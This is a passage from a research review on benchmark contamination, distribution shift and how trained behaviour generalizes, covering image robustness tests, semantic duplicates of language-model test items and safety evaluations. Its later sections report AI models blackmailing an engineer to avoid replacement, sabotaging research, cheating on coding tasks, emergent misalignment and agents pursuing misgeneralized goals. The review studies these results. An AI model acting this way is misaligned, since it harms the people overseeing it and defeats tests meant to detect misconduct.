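| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The best model roughly matches the best person on the first three distortions and does far better on the others. EVA scored 67.5% overall, well above the 55.2% for the best people, and GPT-4o did better than the average person. In similar tests a few years earlier, people had done far better than neural networks.

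This result favours the models most. Networks that had probably trained on few or no images of this kind still recognised more than half of them, so their robustness can't come entirely from training on each kind of image. The rankings on the two corruption benchmarks also support this conclusion. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, about five in six pairs were in the same order on LAION-C (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66). If high ImageNet-C scores came only from training on blur and noise, they would be a worse guide to performance on glitches and mosaics.

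The models may be using cues that wouldn't help elsewhere. At the highest levels, the stickers hide nearly all of the object, so the researchers suspect that models identify the class from the background that is still visible. LAION-C's photographs come from ImageNet, so ImageNet's associations between backgrounds and objects still hold, but they would be less useful after a natural shift that changed the surroundings.

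People and models also make mistakes on different images. Let $p_o$ be the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency is then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more than chance. All the values for LAION-C were below 0.5. Accuracy at the human level therefore doesn't mean that a model recognises objects as people do, or that it would cope with the other unfamiliar images that people can handle.

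### Artificial distortions and undisclosed data

LAION-C hides or scrambles parts of a photograph, while a new style of drawing changes how the object itself looks, so a model that handles one well may not handle the other. *CNS-Bench* (2025) offers limited evidence of a connection between artificial and natural shifts. A ResNet-50 became more accurate on a real shifted dataset after it was fine-tuned on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and the benchmark's synthetic images, in which a shift grows gradually. A comparable experiment for LAION-C would test whether fine-tuning on its distortions improves accuracy on sketches or oddly placed objects.

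The evidence of rarity also applies only to LAION. OpenAI and Google don't disclose what GPT-4o and Gemini trained on, so nobody outside can tell whether their data include similar distortions. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental challenge in *OODBench*. They instead treat an object as unfamiliar if CLIP-like models match it poorly to its class name, often because it is in the background or has an unusual form. This produces a useful set of difficult images, but it can't test whether novelty makes images difficult, because the images were chosen for being difficult for models.

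### Images newer than the model

Photographs taken after a model's training ended avoid both problems, since they are natural images and the model can't have trained on them. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this approach. Its program searches for images uploaded within the past year, along with recent uploads to Flickr, and writes questions to replace those of an older benchmark. When checked by hand, 96% of the answers were correct.

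An upload date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen an image, because people re-upload old pictures and a year-old image may predate the model's cutoff. More importantly, the program reproduces the old benchmark's visual patterns to keep scores comparable, so the new samples come from familiar domains. Liu and colleagues concede that models may still benefit from having memorised recurring objects, scenes and styles. Six models kept roughly the same ranking on the new questions (a rank correlation of 0.83). This is some evidence that memorised test items hadn't determined the old ranking, but little evidence about whether the training data covered the test domains.

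*TiC-CLIP* (2023) shows that later images aren't necessarily a distribution shift. It compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models on images from different years. OpenAI's models did significantly worse on a web retrieval task in which new concepts such as COVID-19 appeared over time, but the two groups were similarly robust on retrieval from Flickr.

Comparing scores on old and new test items can reveal memorisation if the items are equally difficult. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which uses illustrated school exams, all five models scored between 3 and 7 points higher on older exams. The gap is consistent with memorisation, though the newer exams may have been harder.

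### Images generated to order

Image generators let researchers control what is new about a picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of photorealistic images, each with one ordinary image and one showing an impossible count, such as a rabbit with four ears. In the altered images, the style and the animal are familiar and only the number is unusual. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Average accuracy for 16 recent models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on the altered images the models gave the usual number. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by about 4 points, which suggests that recognising the animal makes a model more likely to recall the usual count instead of counting the parts shown.

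Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, found a similar effect in edited versions of famous pictures. After they replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one, some models still named the original person, in up to 72.7% of answers. Almost any web crawl contains a very close match to an edited famous photograph, so the edited version would score very high on nearest-neighbour similarity. That similarity leads to the wrong answer here, because similar training images help only when they have the same right answer as the test image.

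Generated variants can also detect copied test items. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, redrew benchmark images so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. Qwen2-VL initially scored 62% on the original questions and 78% on the variants. After three rounds of training on the originals, it scored 99% and 56%. The 43-point drop exposes the deliberate contamination, but the model's higher initial score on the variants shows that they were easier, which could hide milder cases. The method also can't detect domain contamination, because a model trained on many other speed-limit signs would do well on both versions.

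### How public benchmarks age

A benchmark starts to lose its novelty once it is published. Some of the robot videos in *RoboGaze* (2026) were generated after the release of every model it tested, which is about as strict a guarantee as dates can give that those models had not trained on them. But *RoboGaze* warns that later models may have trained on its published categories and annotation guide.

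LAION-C is vulnerable in the same way. Its images and code are public, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis. But anyone can apply the distortions to new photographs, and *Back to Source* (2026) did so to test a method that adapts models to unfamiliar images during use. If such images reach a web crawl, they would contaminate the domain without duplicating any test image, so a search for copies of LAION-C's images would miss them. The fine-tuning experiment showed how much training on 336,000 such images can help.

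Developers don't always remove the test-set copies they find. The *FineVision* (2025) team used a copy detector to check its open training collection against 66 public test sets, but released the collection with the matches still in it because similarity alone doesn't prove contamination. The obvious remedy is to replace test sets regularly. Liu and colleagues can replace their photographs in an hour or two for about $30, whereas a new LAION-C would require distortions not yet on the web and another round of human testing.

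## Reworded test items in language-model training data

Developers of language models routinely delete copies of test questions from their training text, and they nearly always identify the copies by their wording. They usually search for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a document shares with a test item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared what the developers of nine models had disclosed. The n-grams ranged from 10 to 20 words, and every method the developers described depends on matching text. Such methods can easily miss a question that someone has reworded or solved in another programming language.

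Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate if it has the same meaning as a test item, and they call the presence of such texts soft contamination. Abbas and colleagues used "semantic duplicate" more strictly, for images with nearly the same content. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that finds the volume of a sphere, and the corpus Spiesberger and colleagues searched contains a one-line C function for the same task. The C function is wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but the exercise is the same. Such duplicates can appear without anyone leaking the test, because programmers often write functions like this.

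### Searching an open corpus

The researchers chose Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They searched it as follows:

1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant.
2. An embedding network converted every text and every test item into an embedding, and a program computed the cosine similarities.
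3. For most of the counts, they kept the 100 most similar texts for each test item.
4. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether pairs were semantic duplicates, and the researchers trained two smaller models on its labels. On held-out pairs, these found 84% of the duplicates for competition problems and 89% for MBPP, with few false alarms.

| Benchmark | Test items | Found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
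| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 257 | Semantic duplicates for 100% of items |
| CodeForces (competition programming) | 468 | Semantic duplicates for 77.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 1,000 | Exact copies for at least 49.5% |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 250 | None |

The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for reinforcement learning, the last training stage. Olmo's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the rise. The previous stage had raised the score by more than 10 points with no copies in its data.

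The 77.5% figure for CodeForces depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate, and it reflects coverage of the algorithms tested as much as copying of the problems. Of 1,150 confirmed pairs, 63% were different problems that need the same algorithm, and only 25% repeated the problem almost word for word or paraphrased it in the same language. Much of the difficulty in competition programming lies in seeing which algorithm a problem needs, so many of these "duplicates" are closer to practice problems than to reworded test items.

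The depth of the search also affects the results. Checking only the single closest text for each CodeForces problem gives 28.4%. Searching all the pretraining text instead of 1% of it could only raise the numbers.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates change scores, Spiesberger and colleagues made their own. Each MuSR mystery was generated from a logic tree, which records who had the means, motive and opportunity, so the researchers could generate a new story from the same tree or change branches that don't affect the answer. They paraphrased ZebraLogic's puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and produced new solutions that had to pass the original tests.

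They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table gives accuracy (%) on the half whose items had copies or duplicates in the training data ("matching") and on the other half ("held-out"). Where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate, it shows the kind with the highest matching score.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, matching | Exact copies, held-out | Semantic duplicates, matching | Semantic duplicates, held-out |
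|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training improved Olmo's accuracy on MuSR equally for mysteries it had trained on and those it had not, and exact copies worked as well as new versions. The teacher model may explain part of this result, because the training answers included worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. With a weaker teacher, Olmo's accuracy reached about 82% instead of 87%. Training on texts chosen only for high cosine similarity to the mysteries hardly helped, so a loosely related topic is not enough to produce the improvement.

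The other two benchmarks don't follow this pattern. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles had almost no effect on accuracy, and one combination of changes lowered it to 28%. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied tasks, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves of the benchmark. That gain is uncertain because the researchers found that scores on the two halves could differ by 6 points for no apparent reason.

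### Exact copies against semantic duplicates in a small dose

Assistants aren't trained only on test items, so the researchers also tried a diluted version with MuSR, which had no duplicates in Olmo's own data. They fine-tuned one model on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. A later revision of the paper adds a model trained on exact copies and repeats the comparison on two Qwen models. The table gives accuracy (%) after ten epochs (passes through the data). Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%.

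| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Matching | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Held-out | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Held-out | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Matching | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Held-out | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The Olmo rows seem to cleanly separate memorising from learning. After training on exact copies, the model solved three quarters of the copied mysteries but still scored at chance on the others. Training on semantic duplicates helped less with the matching mysteries but raised accuracy on new ones by 11 points.

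This contrast is weaker than it looks. The difference between 62.4% and 51.2% isn't statistically significant (p = 0.084), though the difference from clean data is (p = 0.037). After five epochs, semantic duplicates gave no benefit (56.5%, compared with 57.4% for clean data). About half of the gap at ten epochs arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. Exact copies also raised held-out accuracy on both Qwen models, by 7 and 12 points.

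With semantic duplicates, all three models' gain over clean data on held-out mysteries was between two thirds and three quarters of their gain on matching ones. With exact copies, the share was about 1%, 17% and 31%. Exact copies can therefore teach a model something general about the benchmark, but most of what they add is knowledge of the copied items.

The training data contain no duplicates of any kind for the held-out mysteries. The model improved on them because it had trained on other mysteries from the same generator, as domain contamination would predict. Semantic duplicates may have worked better on Olmo because four versions of a case are more varied than copies of one. A useful control would add 500 new mysteries whose logic trees match no test item. If they raised accuracy on both halves as much as the duplicates did, having the test items' own logic in the training data would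 add little.

The proportion of duplicates used in the experiment is also questionable. Spiesberger and colleagues call it ecologically valid because they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate a given MBPP exercise. But MBPP exercises are common in programming courses. For CodeForces, they found only a few duplicates per problem among about 350 million texts, so semantic duplicates of hard questions are probably much rarer in practice than in this experiment.

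### Whether the gain reaches other tests of the same skill

If training on mysteries had made the models better at deduction, their scores on other deduction tests should also have risen. The researchers tested Olmo on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, and its accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its original 28.3% after training on MuSR copies or duplicates. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, where accuracy also barely changed. They conclude that the generalization is shallow, extending to semantic duplicates and the benchmark's own distribution but no further.

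Neither control is very sensitive. The TrueDetective paper describes its benchmark as undoable for GPT-3, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to show any improvement on it. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids.

The closest pairing, MBPP and HumanEval, gave the opposite result. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP's own held-out tasks. Training on exact copies lowered HumanEval accuracy to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that the semantic duplicates were rich, high-quality examples that required some generalization. That seems likely, since Claude Opus 4.5 had produced several different solutions per task with a comment above each line. If so, semantic duplicates of test items can also be good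 training examples.

### How many copies it takes

These experiments fine-tune existing models, so they can't show what happens when test items appear during pretraining. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems. The test is generative, so the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, making the largest about a twentieth the size of Olmo-3-7B.

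Accuracy stayed near that of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, rose sharply at around 100 copies, and approached the maximum with more. The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. Either change brought accuracy back to the uncontaminated level, and the models solved at most 2 of the 5,000 problems even after 316 copies.

Here, training on exact copies of test items did not help the models solve reworded versions. But models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so they had little existing ability for the copies to build on. The Qwen results suggest that larger models can learn more from exact copies.

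The effect on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions, appeared much earlier. For each number of copies $R$, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training and $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. With a single copy, almost every model had a lower loss than $E(0)$. If the curve holds, no amount of clean training could match one copy of the test. That is a long extrapolation from five tiny models, but it does show that a model can carry clear traces of a test set that has not yet raised its score.

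Memorised solutions are also fragile. A model that recites a solution of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) must get each one right, so its chance of success is

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_t\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is its loss on token $t$. Unless the loss falls quickly along the solution, long solutions become almost impossible to recite. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, increases the risk at every step. Going from temperature 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with about 2 in those with ten copies or fewer.

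Further training on new text also weakens the effect of copied test items. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that models of up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget test items that had appeared 144 times in their training data. This took more than five times the amount of training text usually considered optimal for a model's size, and many modern models exceed that. New web text probably doesn't dilute domain contamination in the same way, because it adds more programming exercises and puzzles.

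Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, which come from the same source as the test problems but don't repeat them. This lowered the test loss of models pretrained with few or no copies of the test problems. It raised the test loss of heavily contaminated models, apparently by overwriting memorised solutions, though most of the models still improved on problems with changed numbers. Training on similar problems therefore lowered the loss on new ones, which pretraining on copies of the test problems had not done.

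### Detecting contamination from the outside

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure the probability a model assigns to a test item's text, with and without another item from the same benchmark before it. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, the extra item usually raises the probability because it shows what the items are like. If the model was trained on it, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall of memorized text. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls when the extra item is added.

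This score separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly in models with known training data, but it doesn't distinguish sample contamination from domain contamination. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score became high for MMLU questions the model had never seen. It rose only slightly for other question-answering benchmarks and not at all for unrelated books. As the researchers point out, a high score therefore doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. The pattern is another sign that models learn a benchmark's format and style.

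### Where the comparison with images is weak

People can see the difference between a sketch and a photograph, and a classifier can learn it, so researchers can roughly define what it means to remove sketches from a training set. Text benchmarks have no such boundary. MuSR's domain could be the output of one story generator, detective puzzles, or deduction in general. The held-out mysteries also share a plot structure, two suspects and a kind of reasoning with the training mysteries, as well as a style. Testing on them is like training on some sketches of dogs and testing on others, which gives little evidence about the harder case of recognising a sketch after training on photographs.

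The tests also have different purposes. A model that recognises sketches because it trained on sketches can still do what ImageNet-Sketch measures. A reasoning benchmark is meant to measure reasoning in general, so a gain limited to the benchmark is worth much less. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the possible reply that developers may reasonably aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, much as Radford and colleagues hoped to do for images. They say that soft contamination confounds recent benchmark gains but doesn't make them illusory.

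The biggest difference from the research on CLIP is that the language-model studies described here only add test items or their duplicates to the training data. The strongest evidence about CLIP came from removing the drawings from its training data and retraining it. None of the language-model studies does this with the semantic duplicates in a pretraining corpus, so nobody knows how many points of a published score depend on those duplicates.

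## Predicting how goals and safety behaviour generalize

Developers test the safety of an AI system by placing it in invented situations, counting how often it behaves badly, and using the count to predict what it will do in situations they never tried. If its training data included similar situations, a good result has the same two explanations as CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Training may have given the system a disposition that also holds in unfamiliar situations ($G$), or the system may behave well only in situations like those it trained on ($C$). By Bayes' rule, a passed test changes the odds between the two as follows:

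$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{pass})}{P(C\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(C)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 95% chance of passing a test similar to its training under $G$ and a 90% chance under $C$. Passing then multiplies the odds of $G$ over $C$ by only 1.06. On a test unlike anything in training, the chance might be 95% under $G$ as before but 30% under $C$, and passing would multiply the odds by 3.2. Passing the similar test is still good evidence about behaviour in similar situations, and it gives no reason to expect bad behaviour elsewhere.

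The comparison with CLIP is only an analogy, since the image experiments measured recognition, not behaviour. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from safety research in *Teaching Claude Why*. They warn that training on situations close to an evaluation can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

### Agents that ran past the coin

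A simple case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that scores points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Their abilities had generalized, but they were pursuing the wrong goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

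In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The levels varied a lot in layout, but none of that variety separated the two goals. Now suppose that a share $q$ of the training levels has the coin elsewhere, and that an agent running to the right hits such a coin by accident with probability $b$. If both policies can otherwise finish the level, the one that seeks the coin earns

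$$\Delta = 10\,q\,(1-b)$$

more points per level on average. This is zero when $q$ is zero and positive for any other share.

Langosco and colleagues varied $q$ and found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved behaviour at test time, and that larger shares helped further. With $b$ at one half, 2% gives an advantage of only 0.1 points per level, which was evidently enough to produce the improvement.

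Accuracy on drawings rises much less steeply. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, adding the first tenth of the missing sketches produced only about a tenth of the gain. This is probably because the CLIP model has more to learn from the extra examples. The CoinRun agent can already reach any part of the level and only needs to learn what the reward depends on, while a CLIP model trained without sketches has to learn how lines represent fur, muzzles and much else.

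The agents in the 2% condition had trained on some levels exactly like the test levels, so their success shows only that a little coverage was enough. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is better evidence of generalization, because agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. But this doesn't hold for every game. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear. Behaviour improved, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

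An agent can also succeed often while pursuing the wrong goal. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, only 3.63% above the paper's comparison rate. *CoinRun* suggests that the agent may simply have been good at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right.

### Safety training near the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic varied the similarity between training and test in language models. Their tests gave a model tools and a goal in a fictional job, and let it find an unethical way to protect that goal, such as blackmailing the engineer who plans to replace it. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers largely blame a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools. They hypothesise that in other settings the model fell back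 on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems act.

The model was fine-tuned further on several datasets, some very similar to the tests. In the least similar one, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Situations like the tests, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
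| Situations like the tests, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3 |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The last two models score about the same, but the model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misalignment on these broader measures. The same thing seems to have happened in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in dissimilar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. These two models differ in many other ways, so the fine-tuning experiment is better evidence.

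This is close to a direct demonstration that a safety score is less informative when the training resembles the test. But it doesn't support a simple version of the coverage explanation. Thirty million tokens of correct behaviour in very similar situations removed only a third of the misconduct, while three million tokens about other people's dilemmas removed nearly all of it. The reasoning in the responses mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (its written account of Claude's intended values), the misconduct rate went back up to 19%. Perhaps training needs to cover the relevant considerations more than the situations in which they arise.

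In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that what a model read before fine-tuning can change how it generalizes. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining different values, and then fine-tuned both on identical statements of preference about cheese. One copy's documents had justified these preferences by affordability, and the other's by loyalty to American products and culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. As in CoinRun, the fine-tuning examples fit more than one goal, and in this case the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

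Li and colleagues then used the method to reduce agentic misconduct. The documents explained principles about self-preservation, and the fine-tuning data contained only short conversations. The average misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. The test differs from the training data in form, since it involves long tasks, tools and a threat that the model has to discover. It is closer in subject, since the documents discuss the fear of termination and the test threatens the model with replacement.

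Improvement on one safety test also doesn't guarantee improvement on another. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that models trained on single-turn conversations about dilemmas improved across agentic tests only when training combined two reward signals. With a rubric-based reward alone, the model did less harm on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, but didn't meaningfully improve on the agentic misalignment test.

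### Training on one subject and testing on others

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, from OpenAI, is the nearest equivalent to training CLIP on photographs alone. It compared two models that shared 95% of their reinforcement-learning data. The remaining 5% was standard data for one model and conversations about health for the other, which was rewarded in them for traits such as truthfulness and caution. The paper then tested both models on subjects other than health.

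The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, as was one loss. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. In a reverse experiment, a model whose added data excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

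Good behaviour in these experiments spread beyond the subject of the added data, but the experiments did not remove other subjects from the rest of the training data. The model's pretraining data and the shared 95% could contain many examples of honest coding, and the health conversations might have made those examples more influential. Experiments that exclude a domain only from CLIP's fine-tuning data have the same problem.

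Jagadeesh and colleagues also ask how far their evaluations are out of distribution. A coding test and a health conversation look different, but both may depend on honesty, which the training rewarded. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis that, if alignment consists of a few broad traits, training on them in one domain should help in all the others. On that view, the evaluations are out of distribution in subject but not in the trait they test.

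The experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. In the main experiment, which covered many subjects, rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gains. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, but the model also did better on questions that neither model refused. The model improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points over all 53 evaluations. The subsets measure different things, so the gap may mean little, but it is a reason for caution in using the larger figure to predict behaviour in deployment.

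In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, in simulated drone flight and in customer-records software. The agents learned the training tasks about equally well from both teachers, but on new tasks they had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one.

Their explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. In a simple control problem, let a matrix $Q$ describe the task and let $K(Q)$ be the best way to control the system. The Lipschitz constant of $K$ measures how fast the right behaviour can change as the task changes:

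$$\text{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}.$$

Slutzky and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the controller must also withstand worst-case disturbances. The link to coverage follows from the definition. If a learned controller $\hat{K}$ is exactly right on a training task $Q'$, its error on a new task $Q$ satisfies

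$$\lVert \hat{K}(Q)-K(Q)\rVert\le\big(\text{Lip}(\hat{K})+\text{Lip}(K)\big)\,\lVert Q-Q'\rVert.$$

A larger constant means the nearest training task has to be closer to give the same guarantee. This is a reason why competence on new tasks may be a poor guide to safety on them. However, the guarantee is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that safe controllers must generalize worse, and a language model is not a linear control system.

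### Pretraining text about AI systems

Before any safety training, language models are also trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and articles about dangerous machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the effect of this text by changing it and training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one condition, a list of blocked terms was used to filter out most discussion of AI. In two others, about 1% of the data consisted of documents about AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

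The models chose between a good and a bad action in each question, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any later training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
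|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Documents about bad behaviour affected only the questions they matched, but documents about good behaviour helped almost equally on matched and unmatched questions, so their effect generalized beyond the situations they described. It didn't have to generalize very far, though, because both groups of questions came from writing about AI safety, were written by the same model, and had the same two-choice format.

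The high figures, 45% and 51%, are also hard to interpret, because random answers would be bad 50% of the time and a model with hardly any preference could score about the same. The 9% and 6% are much clearer signs of a learned tendency. This tendency survived the usual later training. The model trained on the good documents then made bad choices on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. Oddly, the model trained on the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one at this stage.

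Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their idea that a model relies on general expectations about AI when a situation doesn't resemble its safety training. If so, a situation missing from safety training may still be covered elsewhere in the training data, by fiction in which AI behaves badly.

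### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other harmful data have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0 to 40.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice, its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

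This is the best evidence against applying the CLIP results directly to dispositions. The insecure code contained no references to Nazis and no medical advice, so coverage in the fine-tuning data can't explain the new behaviour. A model seems able to learn something general about what kind of character it is playing and apply it in situations very different from the examples.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly after narrow training. The model's internal activations on the test questions before that training could help predict which answers would become misaligned. The training also shifted the activations for training and test prompts in partly the same directions. A measure based on these activations might eventually help predict how behaviour generalizes, as nearest-neighbour similarity does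 for images, but the results are too preliminary to rely on.

When harmful training data is mixed with ordinary data, whether a model gives misaligned answers can still depend on how closely the prompt resembles the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions required the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Another version was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

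After training that included the harmless conversations, the model passed the standard questions but still showed the misaligned behaviour whenever a prompt looked like the bad examples. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. CLIP can learn a comparable shortcut when it trains on sketches of only some classes.

Pretraining may also supply some of the coverage that the narrow fine-tuning lacks. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that misaligned fine-tuning strengthens. Amplifying single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with those features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The model may therefore be reusing a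 character it had already learned, but nobody has shown this by removing the stories and retraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents about good AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

### A goal is not a class label

A sketch of a dog has a right answer, and a test shows directly whether a model gives it. A goal has to be inferred from behaviour. Langosco and colleagues express the inference as

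$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

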